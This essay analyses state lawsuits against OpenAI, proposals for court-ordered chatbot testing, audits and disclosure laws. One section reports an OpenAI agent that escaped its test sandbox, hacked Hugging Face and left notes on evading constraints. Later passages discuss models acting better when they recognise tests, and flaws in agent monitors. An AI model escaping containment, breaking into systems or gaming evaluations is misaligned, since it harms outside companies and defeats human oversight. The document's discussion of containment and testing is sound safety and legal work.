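OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants policies that apply to the whole industry. According to company figures reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Neither figure is much evidence about the teenagers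 in the lawsuits. If one teenage user in a hundred spent five hours a day on ChatGPT, that would add only three minutes to the average, and a teenager who uses it for homework may also use it for something else late at night.

### What the states want ordered

Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each willful violation, damages, and an injunction against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. Its most detailed request would stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 unless it notifies parents, gets verifiable consent and meets other conditions taken from the federal children's privacy law. Florida also asks the judge to forbid "the acts and practices set forth above". Under Florida's rules, as under the federal ones, an injunction can't refer back to the complaint, so a judge couldn't grant that request as written. Lawyers often draft the specific terms later,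 though New Mexico did so against Meta with little success.

The October suits differ considerably in what they seek, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Iowa seeks up to $40,000 per violation, reimbursement for consumers and deletion of data OpenAI obtained from Iowans. It would let the company collect sensitive information only with age verification, informed consent and openness about how it uses the data. Nebraska seeks $50,000 per violation under its law on online services used by minors, while Idaho seeks $5,000. If courts counted 25,000 violations in each state, Iowa could collect $1 billion and Idaho $125 million for the same conduct.

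### The Hugging Face incident

According to a letter to OpenAI from fifteen attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), an experimental OpenAI agent exploited a software vulnerability in July 2026 to escape its testing environment and reach the internet, then spent days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The letter cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't notice for a week. The agent reportedly broke into a second company, and it also left notes telling future agents how to "free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints", according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. OpenAI called the incident "an important moment for AI safety".

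The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve the notes. They also asked it to list every step of its response and any earlier case in which one of its agents had broken into a system. Their letter should prevent OpenAI from arguing that it deleted the records before it could foresee a lawsuit.

Iowa's suit includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The state wants OpenAI to suspend new tests of advanced models until third parties verify that the safeguards are adequate. Idaho wants to bar OpenAI from testing or deploying such models outside secure environments that an independent party has verified. It also wants to require OpenAI to report incidents in which autonomous systems exceed their controls or gain unauthorized access.

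*OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists only one Iowa law, the state's Consumer Fraud Act. The act is an odd fit for this count because the agent's known victims were companies, not Iowa consumers. Iowa can argue that OpenAI misled consumers about how well it controls its systems, but the natural remedy for that is a correction, which is much narrower than an order halting tests in another state.

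### A framework for remedies

Lawyers drafting these orders can use *Designing Technology Remedies*, a May 2026 framework for which Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies. Four of its eight authors work at Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing chatbot companies. The researchers also consulted attorneys general's offices, plaintiffs' lawyers, technologists and scholars, a list that doesn't mention the companies' lawyers. This is a reason for some skepticism about how demanding the recommendations are. The conflict of interest matters less for the measurement tools, because a good measurement could also show that a product is harmless.

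The framework sorts remedies into harm prevention, harm mitigation and governance. Harm prevention changes the product, for example by making default settings safer for minors or banning a dangerous feature. Harm mitigation helps users avoid or report bad experiences, for example through parental controls and a reporting system with deadlines for replies. Governance remedies change how the company makes decisions and who checks them. Chapman and colleagues recommend combining all three.

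They warn that training alone may underperform, and so may remedies that rely on users' consent to the use or sharing of their data. Most people click "agree" without reading, so a company can get valid consent while changing very little. This is a reason to doubt that Iowa's request for informed consent would achieve much, though the accompanying age checks could still have some effect.

### Four ways to check whether a remedy works

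The universal holdout is the most informative of the governance tools. The company picks a random group, perhaps 1 percent of users, and keeps them off all new features for six months or a year. Because the group is random, a later difference between its members and other users probably comes from the features. Companies usually test a new feature on a random group of users for only a few weeks, so they can miss effects that build up slowly or come from many small changes combined.

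OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Suppose the holdout group has the same rate, and the new features raise it to 0.165 percent in the other group. Each group would need about 1.1 million users to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. ChatGPT has more than enough users for this, but a small chatbot company doesn't. Keeping an old model running for a year also costs money. The order should exempt safety fixes from the holdout, so that everyone gets them, and should name the outcomes in advance, so that the company can't later pick the ones that make it look good.

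An increase would still be ambiguous, because a new feature might make people feel worse or only make them more willing to confide in ChatGPT. An outside firm could help distinguish these by surveying random samples of both groups without knowing who was in which. It would ask everyone the same questions, such as whether they had avoided friends that week to talk to the chatbot. If 4 percent of one group and 5 percent of the other said yes, the firm would need about 6,700 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The people in the worst condition are probably the least likely to answer, so the survey would understate severe harm.

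Chapman and colleagues also recommend an independent monitor with authority to audit the company. For a chatbot, the monitor should be able to test the live product from ordinary accounts that the company can't recognize. Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they were running. A chatbot company could similarly route known test accounts to a more cautious model. Even if the company is honest, the model may recognize a test from its wording and behave better than usual.

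The last tool is a public document archive like the one that grew out of the tobacco cases. An AI archive could hold internal test results, launch reviews and the research behind them, released after a year or two. It would have to exclude chat logs, for privacy, and instructions for weapons. Employees would have another reason, besides the threat of discovery, to write less down. Chapman and colleagues would also give independent researchers a safe harbor, which would protect them when they study the product, so outsiders wouldn't depend entirely on what the company had chosen to record.

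### Drafting a chatbot order

Even if a state proved its case, an order that "ChatGPT must respond safely to users in crisis" would fail for the reason the court gave in LabMD's case, since experts would disagree about what "safely" requires. The version here covers only suicidal crises, and its numbers are illustrative. A real order should take its numbers from a baseline test of current chatbots.

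The order first has to define what it covers. If it named GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, it wouldn't apply to that model's successors. It should instead cover every model that answers consumers in the state through ChatGPT. Each model should be tested together with its hidden instructions, memory and filters, because these can change its behavior as much as replacing the model can.

For the test conversations, clinicians would write descriptions of users that cover what troubles them, how they talk and what they reveal as the conversation goes on. A second language model would play the user, because a fixed script can't adapt to ChatGPT's replies. Some conversations would last ten messages, others several hundred, and others would stretch over simulated weeks with ChatGPT's memory turned on. Long conversations need their own pass mark, because good results on short ones could otherwise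 hide the weakness that OpenAI has admitted.

A conversation would count as a failure if ChatGPT gave information about methods, encouraged the user's plan, discouraged the user from telling someone, or didn't offer crisis help within two replies of a clear statement of intent. Two clinicians would grade each conversation separately, and a third would settle disagreements. The test should also include harmless conversations, such as a novelist's questions about a grieving character, with a limit on how many ChatGPT may treat as emergencies. Without that limit, OpenAI could pass by showing a crisis line to everyone.

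An independent laboratory, approved by both sides, should hold the test set. OpenAI could train its model on the questions if it had them, and the state has an interest in making them too hard. OpenAI would get a few hundred examples so that it knew what to prepare for. Testing would still reveal the other questions to OpenAI, because every test conversation ends up in its logs. The order should therefore forbid the company to search for them or train on them, and the laboratory should replace them after each full test.

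### Setting the pass mark

Suppose the judge wants fewer than 1 percent of long test conversations to fail, and the laboratory runs 3,000 of them. A system that fails exactly 1 percent of the time will average 30 failures, but could easily produce 25 or 35 by chance. The order therefore has to specify who has the burden of proof. OpenAI should have to show that its system meets the standard before it passes, and the state should have to show that the system falls short before a judge punishes anyone. This requires two cutoffs with a gap between them, a lower number of failures for passing and a higher one for punishment.

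| Failures in 3,000 long conversations | What the result supports | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | The true rate is below 1 percent | OpenAI passes |
| 21 to 39 | Too close to call | OpenAI submits a correction plan, and the laboratory retests within 30 days |
| 40 or more | The true rate is above 1 percent | OpenAI pays a sum fixed in the order and, within 72 hours, restores the last version that passed or shortens sessions to a length at which ChatGPT does pass |

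A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent would fall in the top row less than 5 percent of the time, and the same is true of the bottom row. A system with a true rate of 0.5 percent would pass about 92 percent of the time, so OpenAI's system would need to be comfortably below the limit to pass reliably. These figures assume 3,000 different scenarios. If the laboratory ran 300 scenarios ten times each, failures would cluster in the same few scenarios, and the margin of error would be wider.

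Retesting is essential because a single update can change a model's behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The order could require a full test before each new model and every three months. Before smaller changes, it could require a quick test of 300 long conversations, followed by a full test if the model failed in seven or more. The quick test would catch a jump to a 5 percent failure rate about 99 times in 100 but would usually miss a rise from 0.5 to 1 percent.

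The laboratory would publish each result within 30 days, broken down by conversation length and model version, while keeping unused questions secret. Parents could then compare versions, and other states could copy the test.

### How ChatGPT could pass and still harm people

OpenAI's 2025 estimates imply that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal intent. If 1 percent of them got a reply that failed the test, that would be 12,000 people a week. Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits, and Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, answered "we refuse to accept that" (Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). An order with a permitted failure rate above zero would allow some bad outcomes, and a rate of zero would be impossible to verify.

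The test also depends on the simulated users being realistic. They eventually state their intent, while a real teenager may only hint at it, joke about it or write in a mixture of languages. ChatGPT could pass and still miss most users who never state their intent clearly.

Other harms fall outside the definition of failure. A boy who talks to ChatGPT for six hours a day and gives up his friends might receive a correct crisis message every time he needs one. The order would do nothing for a man whose delusions ChatGPT encourages, as Jane Doe alleges happened to her former boyfriend. The required reply may also not help, because a user who has seen the same hotline number forty times will probably stop reading it. The holdout and the survey are better suited to finding these problems, but they measure outcomes that OpenAI only partly controls, so their results should lead to a review of the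 rules and not to a fine.

### An order for autonomous agents

A failure rate is the wrong basis for an order about agents, because an agent that escapes even once can break into a company that never agreed to deal with OpenAI. As with Meta's chatbots, 3,000 tests without a failure couldn't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in 1,000. At that rate, a developer running 10,000 agents a day would have nearly ten escapes a day.

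An agent order should therefore regulate the agent's surroundings more than its behavior. It could require that the test environment have no network route to the internet, that the agent have no access to working passwords for outside systems, and that a separate machine record everything the agent does. It could also require an automatic shutdown when the agent tries to make an outside connection, and a report to the state and any victim within 24 hours. An engineer can check most of these requirements by inspection. The inspection should include having a model at least as capable as the one under test try to break out, because the July escape used a software flaw that an ordinary checklist might have missed.

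An order covering agents also has to apply earlier than one covering chatbots. A chatbot mostly endangers the public after release, so testing it before release is early enough. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during testing, so an agent order has to cover models that no customer has used. Iowa's request for a halt is therefore understandable, but a complete halt could also stop the tests needed to find out whether the safeguards work. Idaho's version is easier to defend because it would let testing continue in a verified environment. Idaho's lawyers would still have to define "advanced" and "secure" precisely enough for a judge to enforce the order.

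A state court can order OpenAI to treat Iowa's users differently, but the company can't set up separate laboratory containment for Iowa. An order about testing would in practice apply to all of OpenAI's work, most of it in California, and OpenAI would surely argue that one state can't regulate conduct in another. It could also face conflicting orders from Iowa and Idaho. On November 12, a group of nonprofits went further than either state and sued five AI companies to stop them from developing advanced systems that the nonprofits say spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). A ban on development would be simpler to write than a containment rule, but a court would need much stronger evidence to justify it.

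## What lawsuits reveal that audits and disclosure laws do not

The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion relied on press reports, though some of them may eventually get the records through discovery. An outside auditor could have read the agent's logs within days, and a disclosure law could have required OpenAI to report the intrusion to a regulator.

### METR at Anthropic

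In the most thorough recent audit of an AI company, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

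Readers can't check that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. So the public knows, for example, that METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but not what those estimates were.

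Access to the private report was still useful. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The states suing Meta needed years to make the same kind of comparison between private and public figures.

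In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic more bluntly, writing that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a later review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it made no redactions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but if it had used its veto, the public might never have heard of the review.

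METR could not force Anthropic to disclose information. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A judge could have ordered a defendant to disclose that split if it was relevant to the case. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, whereas a plaintiff's lawyer doesn't depend on the company's invitation.

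A lawsuit probably wouldn't have made the redacted evidence public either. Estimates of algorithmic progress are an obvious trade secret, and most judges would let Anthropic keep them confidential under a protective order. But a judge would have the final say, and a newspaper could ask the judge to reconsider. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the company itself should decide which information that is.

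### What the disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify, according to the text at Counsel Stack. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office.

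New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments signed in March made it very similar to California's law, but companies will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and will have only 72 hours to report an incident. That office can also write its own rules (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois passed a third law in July that adds an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

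The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are closer to discovery than anything in the state laws because the regulator can ask its own questions, but most of the answers will stay confidential.

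Under the state laws, too, the public sees only part of what companies disclose. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it describes the redactions where possible and keeps the full text for five years. California has the same rule (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). New York's public records law won't cover incident reports, but the new office will publish anonymized totals once a year from 2028.

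The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California defines incidents the same way, and its law was in force when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception. Outsiders can't easily find out whether it filed a report, because California keeps these reports confidential as well.

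AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing product rules into a statute, but it leaves open how to check whether a company's disclosures are true. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. State laws like SB 53 also may not last. A House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also override them while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

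### How the three compare

| | Lawsuit | METR's assessment of Anthropic | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The opponent, within limits the judge sets | METR and Anthropic together, and Anthropic dropped one | The legislature, in advance |
| Past messages | Yes, if relevant, unprivileged and not deleted | Only what the company shares | No |
| Testimony under oath | Yes | No | No |
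| Penalty for hiding facts | Fines, facts treated as proven, or loss of the case | METR's public criticism | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Timing | Usually years after the harm | Under three months, with no harm needed | At each release, and within days of an incident |
| Coverage | Companies that someone sues, on topics relevant to the claims | Companies that agree | All large developers, but only catastrophic risks |
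| What the public gets | Documents that lawyers file or show at trial, unless sealed | Conclusions, and the evidence the company allows | Frameworks and summaries, with redactions |

The biggest advantage of a lawsuit is access to past messages and drafts, because a company's summary can satisfy a regulator and still mislead. In 2001 the drug company Merck internally analyzed two trials of its painkiller Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or cognitive impairment. Counting every death, it found 34 among 1,069 patients taking the drug and 12 among 1,078 taking a placebo. The figures it sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that July left out most deaths after patients stopped treatment, which narrowed the gap to 29 deaths against 17. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal of the University of Washington reported this in 2008 using documents from lawsuits against Merck, which rejected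 the criticism. Even the FDA, which had far more power over Merck than California has over OpenAI, didn't get the more worrying analysis in time.

An AI company could do something similar with a transparency report. It might test a model with and without safety filters to see whether it helps with biological weapons, then summarize only the results with filters. An auditor with good access might find the omitted results. A lawyer could find them too, and could then question the summary's author under oath about the omission.

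The lawyer has to know what to ask for, though, and few lawyers have run a model evaluation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute and two partners are preparing a guide to discovery against technology companies, based on court dockets and interviews. One of the partners is Tech Justice Law, whose page *Ensuring AI Safety* links to a November 2026 commentary on the questions litigators should ask. Researchers could help a lot, because someone who has worked on safety testing would know to request the results for versions of a model that the company decided not to release.

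### Wagner and Schwartz on what lawsuits teach

*When All Else Fails* (2007), by University of Texas law professor Wendy Wagner, is the best-known argument for lawsuits as a source of information about dangerous products. Regulators depend on manufacturers for data about risk, have small budgets and face political pressure to leave companies alone. Injury lawyers usually get paid only if they win, so they have a strong reason to keep investigating, and a judge can make the company cooperate. Wagner wants lawsuits to supplement regulation, not replace it.

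Her evidence is mainly case histories, including the tobacco litigation. These show that lawsuits can uncover what regulators missed, but not how often this happens, because cases where lawyers found nothing are rarely written up.

Documents from lawsuits can also lead people to the wrong conclusion, because evidence that a company was careless may be poor evidence that its product caused the harm alleged. A 1984 trial over silicone breast implants turned up internal papers showing how little the manufacturer, Dow Corning, had tested them. A court order kept the papers from the public for years. After the FDA saw documents from the litigation, its commissioner asked surgeons in January 1992 to stop using the implants. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, found that ruptures and other local complications were common. But it found no convincing evidence for the claim,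 made in many of the lawsuits, that implants caused diseases throughout the body.

Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, studies what defendants learn from being sued. For *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012), she examined five police departments that systematically review the suits against them. The departments learned from the suits about incidents that had never appeared in civilian complaints or officers' reports, and the closed case files were often more thorough than internal investigations. But Schwartz had found earlier that most departments paid little attention to the suits against them and left them to the city's lawyers.

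Hospitals do better at learning from lawsuits. In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Schwartz combined a national survey with 35 interviews of people who manage risk and patient safety. More than 95 percent of the hospitals in her study used information from lawsuits in their safety work. Respondents had some reason to exaggerate, since learning from lawsuits is part of their job, but they also gave specific accounts of how they used the information.

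Anesthesiologists went further in the 1980s, when their professional society began pooling closed malpractice claims from insurers. By 1990 it had 1,541 claims. About a third involved breathing problems, and reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented many of these. Chatbot companies' insurers could eventually share closed claims in the same way, with names removed. The sample would still be badly skewed, because most injured people never sue, but it could reveal a pattern that no single company would notice in its own cases.

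### Does the fear of discovery stop companies from testing?

The main objection to this argument is that a company can avoid handing over damaging evidence by never creating it. Wagner made the point herself in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). A plaintiff has to prove that a chemical caused her illness, and she will probably fail if nobody has studied it. A manufacturer that does no research is therefore safer in court than one that does.

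Jurors may make this worse. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi gave about 500 adults descriptions of a car company that had left out a safety feature. People who read that the company had carefully weighed the cost against the lives at stake were inclined to punish it for that, and putting a higher value on each life didn't help the company. These were short written scenarios, so a real jury that heard from the engineers might react differently. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before knowing who the jurors will be.

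The clearest real-world examples are R.J. Reynolds' closure of its animal laboratory and Meta's restrictions on its researchers. Both companies were already facing or expecting many lawsuits, and we know what they did only because someone wrote it down. Nobody can count the tests that companies quietly decided against, so the problem could be much more common than the documents suggest.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of lawsuits doesn't always stop organizations from examining or disclosing their failures. Schwartz found that hospitals had generally become more open about errors, even though patients kept suing them. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning only two months after the Raines sued it, when it must have known that plaintiffs would quote the estimate. Companies also need many tests for ordinary business reasons. A company can't sell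 a coding model without measuring how well it codes, and a model that insults customers costs it money.

The deterrent is probably strongest for tests that would matter only to safety and that the company expects to go badly, such as a study of whether heavy chatbot use makes lonely teenagers lonelier. That study wouldn't help sell the product, and a bad result would be strong evidence against the company at trial. For tests that the company needs anyway, the more likely effect is what happened at Meta, where the research went ahead but the lawyers edited the slides.

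### Proposed solutions

One proposal is to protect a company's self-critical analysis, so that it could investigate its own failures without giving the results to plaintiffs. A federal court applied a version of this protection to hospital staff meetings in 1970, but other courts have mostly been unwilling to extend it. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect routine safety reviews done before an accident, reasoning that companies have plenty of other reasons to do them, including avoiding lawsuits. But in 2005 Congress protected analyses that hospitals send to designated patient safety organizations. This complicates Schwartz's evidence, because some of the openness she found may depend on that protection.

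A broad privilege for AI companies would be a mistake, because it would have hidden most of what the public has learned about Meta's research. A narrower rule could protect opinions and recommendations but not data. Plaintiffs would then get the share of long conversations in which a chatbot missed a crisis, but not the memo arguing for a delayed launch, even though the memo is better evidence that executives knew about the danger.

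Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company makes its product safer after an injury, the plaintiff can't use the change to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. She can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the change was feasible if the company denies it. The rule limits what a jury hears, not what the company must hand over in discovery. Courts have also often held that the rule doesn't cover the tests that led to the change.

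The rule also suits chatbots poorly because companies update them constantly. Suppose a chatbot harms one user in February, the company improves its crisis replies in March, and the chatbot harms another user in April. The rule applies to the March change in the first user's trial but not in the second's. In California's state courts, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, the equivalent rule is weaker. The state's supreme court held in 1974 that it doesn't apply to strict liability claims, in which a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. The court thought a mass producer would be foolish to leave a product dangerous and invite more lawsuits. That seems right when the danger is already public, but less so when a repair would alert people to a problem nobody has noticed.

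Mandatory testing addresses the objection more directly, since a company can't choose to stay ignorant if the law requires it to test. The European law requires evaluations of the most capable models. California and New York mostly require a company to follow its own framework, which lets it promise very little. Even a strict mandate would need as much detail as a court order, or companies could run tests too weak to find anything. Wagner's own suggestion, in 1997, was that a manufacturer that skipped basic tests should have to prove that its product didn't cause the injury. This is attractive for chatbots, because the companies are far better able than families to run the experiments.

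The last proposal is a safe harbor, which shields a company from some liability if it meets a set standard. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed giving developers a defense against injury suits if an approved private body had certified their models. This would encourage testing, but the certifier would have to keep up with the technology, and developers would prefer to hire a lenient one. A company should at least lose the protection if it hid a bad result from the certifier. A plaintiff would need discovery to prove that, so the safe harbor couldn't block discovery completely.

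### Harms that haven't happened yet

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff has to show an injury that has happened or is about to happen. A general fear that someone will use a model to start a pandemic won't usually qualify. If a model can already help someone do that but nobody has tried, no one has a case, and the company can't be made to hand over its test results in discovery. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November will have to deal with this problem.

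Audits are much better than lawsuits at finding problems before anyone is hurt. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems.

Disclosure laws focus on large-scale risks and can miss the harms to individuals that lawsuits reveal. A teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot falls far below New York's threshold of 50 people, so the company wouldn't have to report it there. It would have to describe how it handles the risk of a biological attack, although no family has sued over one.

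Some lawsuits indirectly produce evidence about catastrophic risks. The testimony about OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board came from a dispute over a charity's promises. The Tumbler Ridge suits could show how OpenAI's staff handle warnings about a violent user, and a company that mishandles those may also mishandle warnings about a dangerous model. But a review process can work well for user accounts and badly for unreleased models, or the reverse, so this is weak evidence.

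The state disclosure laws could partly fix this, because they create a claim that doesn't depend on an injury. In California and New York, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If such a case survived a motion to dismiss, the state could demand internal messages and question the safety team under oath before any catastrophe happened. It could also request the unredacted documents, which the company has to keep for five years. New York's law doesn't let private plaintiffs bring these claims, so a case there depends on the attorney general having a reason to suspect a violation. An auditor such as METR might provide that reason, if the company doesn't redact the auditor's findings.

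## Whether courts should write safety specifications

Discovery can show that a company tested its chatbot badly without showing what a good test would be. If the case ends in an injunction or a consent decree, the judge and the two sides' lawyers have to work that out. Legal scholars have argued for fifty years, mostly about schools, prisons and cigarettes, over whether judges and lawyers are the right people to do this.

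### Why one change leads to others

A trial works well when each side can bring evidence and arguments on a definite question. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) argues that it works badly when every part of the answer affects every other part. He gives the example of a woman who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether a museum wants the Cézanne depends on whether it is getting the Renoir, so the lawyers can't argue about one painting at a time. Fuller calls such problems polycentric and compares them to a spider web, in which pulling one strand changes the tension throughout.

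Even an ordinary injury case can contain a hidden problem of this kind. If a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing, and the line's other crossings are just like it, the railway has to build underpasses at all of them. Blasting accidents might then kill more people than the underpasses save. The same difficulty arises if a judge orders OpenAI to offer crisis help more readily. ChatGPT will miss fewer suicidal users but interrupt more novelists writing about suicide, and some people in distress may move to a chatbot with no safeguards. The judge hears from a bereaved family and from OpenAI, but not from the other users the order would affect.

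Something similar happened with trucks. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued the makers of heavy-duty diesel engines that recognized the official emissions test and ran cleaner during it. To settle, the manufacturers agreed to meet the 2004 standards by October 2002. Trucking companies expected the new engines to cost more and burn more fuel, so they bought extra trucks before the deadline. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2008), in *Regulation by Litigation*, conclude that the settlement left more dirty trucks on the road for years. They are fierce critics of making rules this way and see no public benefit in it. Trucking companies also bought trucks early, before the EPA's ordinary 2007 standards took effect, so regulators can cause the same problem.

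Fuller admitted that nearly every case has some side effects like these, so the question is how much they matter. By that measure, Judge Biedscheid's 48-hour deadline for reviewing abuse reports suits a court well, because it changes little except Meta's staffing. He refused to order a redesign of the recommendation algorithm, which would have changed what every teenager in New Mexico saw.

Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and political scientist, raised a more practical objection in *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977). He argued that judges learn about a social problem from whichever case reaches them and seldom find out how their orders worked. In 1971 a judge ordered the Washington, D.C., public schools to equalize per-pupil spending on teachers across elementary schools, to within 5 percent. The school system complied largely by moving specialist teachers, such as music teachers, between schools.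 An AI company could likewise meet a court's numerical target without helping the people the judge meant to help.

### Setting goals and revising them

The best-known defense of active judges is *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), by the Harvard law professor Abram Chayes. He argued that courts might be better at gathering information than people assumed, because each side has a strong reason to produce evidence and attack the other's, the judge can hire independent experts, and no bureaucracy filters the information before it reaches the judge. The internal figures that emerged in the Meta cases support this argument.

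Chayes was less sure that a generalist judge could predict the effects of an order. He thought court-ordered changes to electoral districts had worked reasonably well, but that the results of school desegregation were mixed at best. One likely reason is that anyone can check whether districts have equal populations by counting people. With software, a judge doesn't always have to predict the effects of an order, because a company can test a new crisis reply on a random group of users before the judge makes the rule permanent, an option that judges who supervised prisons didn't have.

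Charles Sabel and William Simon argue in *Destabilization Rights* (2004) that the orders have also changed. Older decrees tried to list every step an institution had to take, in one document that was hard to amend. Newer ones set goals, measure the institution's results against those of similar institutions, and let the people affected revise the goals as they learn. Sabel and Simon describe this shift in schools, mental hospitals, prisons, police departments and public housing. *Courts As Institutional Reformers* (2017) calls the newer type "framework" decrees. The evidence that they work better is thin, and Sabel and Simon admit that their optimism rests on casual observation.

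The old criticism that such orders depend on people the judge never sees applies less to software. The results of an order to a prison's director depend on the guards, but a change to ChatGPT's code reaches every user at once.

Comparison with similar institutions is harder to transfer to AI companies, because they treat their methods as trade secrets, whereas one school district will usually tell another how it teaches reading. An order telling OpenAI to keep improving would fail for the same reason as the order against LabMD. A workable order would let the company choose its method but fix the measurement, the deadline and the procedure for revision. For example, a panel with members chosen by each side could replace the test conversations every year while the permitted failure rate stayed the same.

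### Lawsuits, regulation or both

Economists ask whether the threat of damages makes companies careful enough without any rules. The standard answer comes from *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. In the model, a company spends an amount *x* on care, and an accident causing harm *h* occurs with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The socially optimal spending minimizes the total expected cost, *x + p(x)h*. But the company has assets of only *y*, and injured people sue it with probability *q*. So it minimizes its own expected cost, *x + p(x)q × min(h, y)*, and spends too little whenever it might escape a suit or couldn't pay in full.

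To see how much this matters, suppose an AI developer could cause $10 billion of harm and the probability of an accident is 1/(1 + *x*), with *x* in millions of dollars. These numbers are illustrative.

| The developer's situation | Spending on care | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Always sued, and can pay in full | $99 million | 1% |
| Sued one time in four, and can pay in full | $49 million | 2% |
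| Always sued, but has only $400 million | $19 million | 5% |
| Sued one time in four, and has only $400 million | $9 million | 10% |

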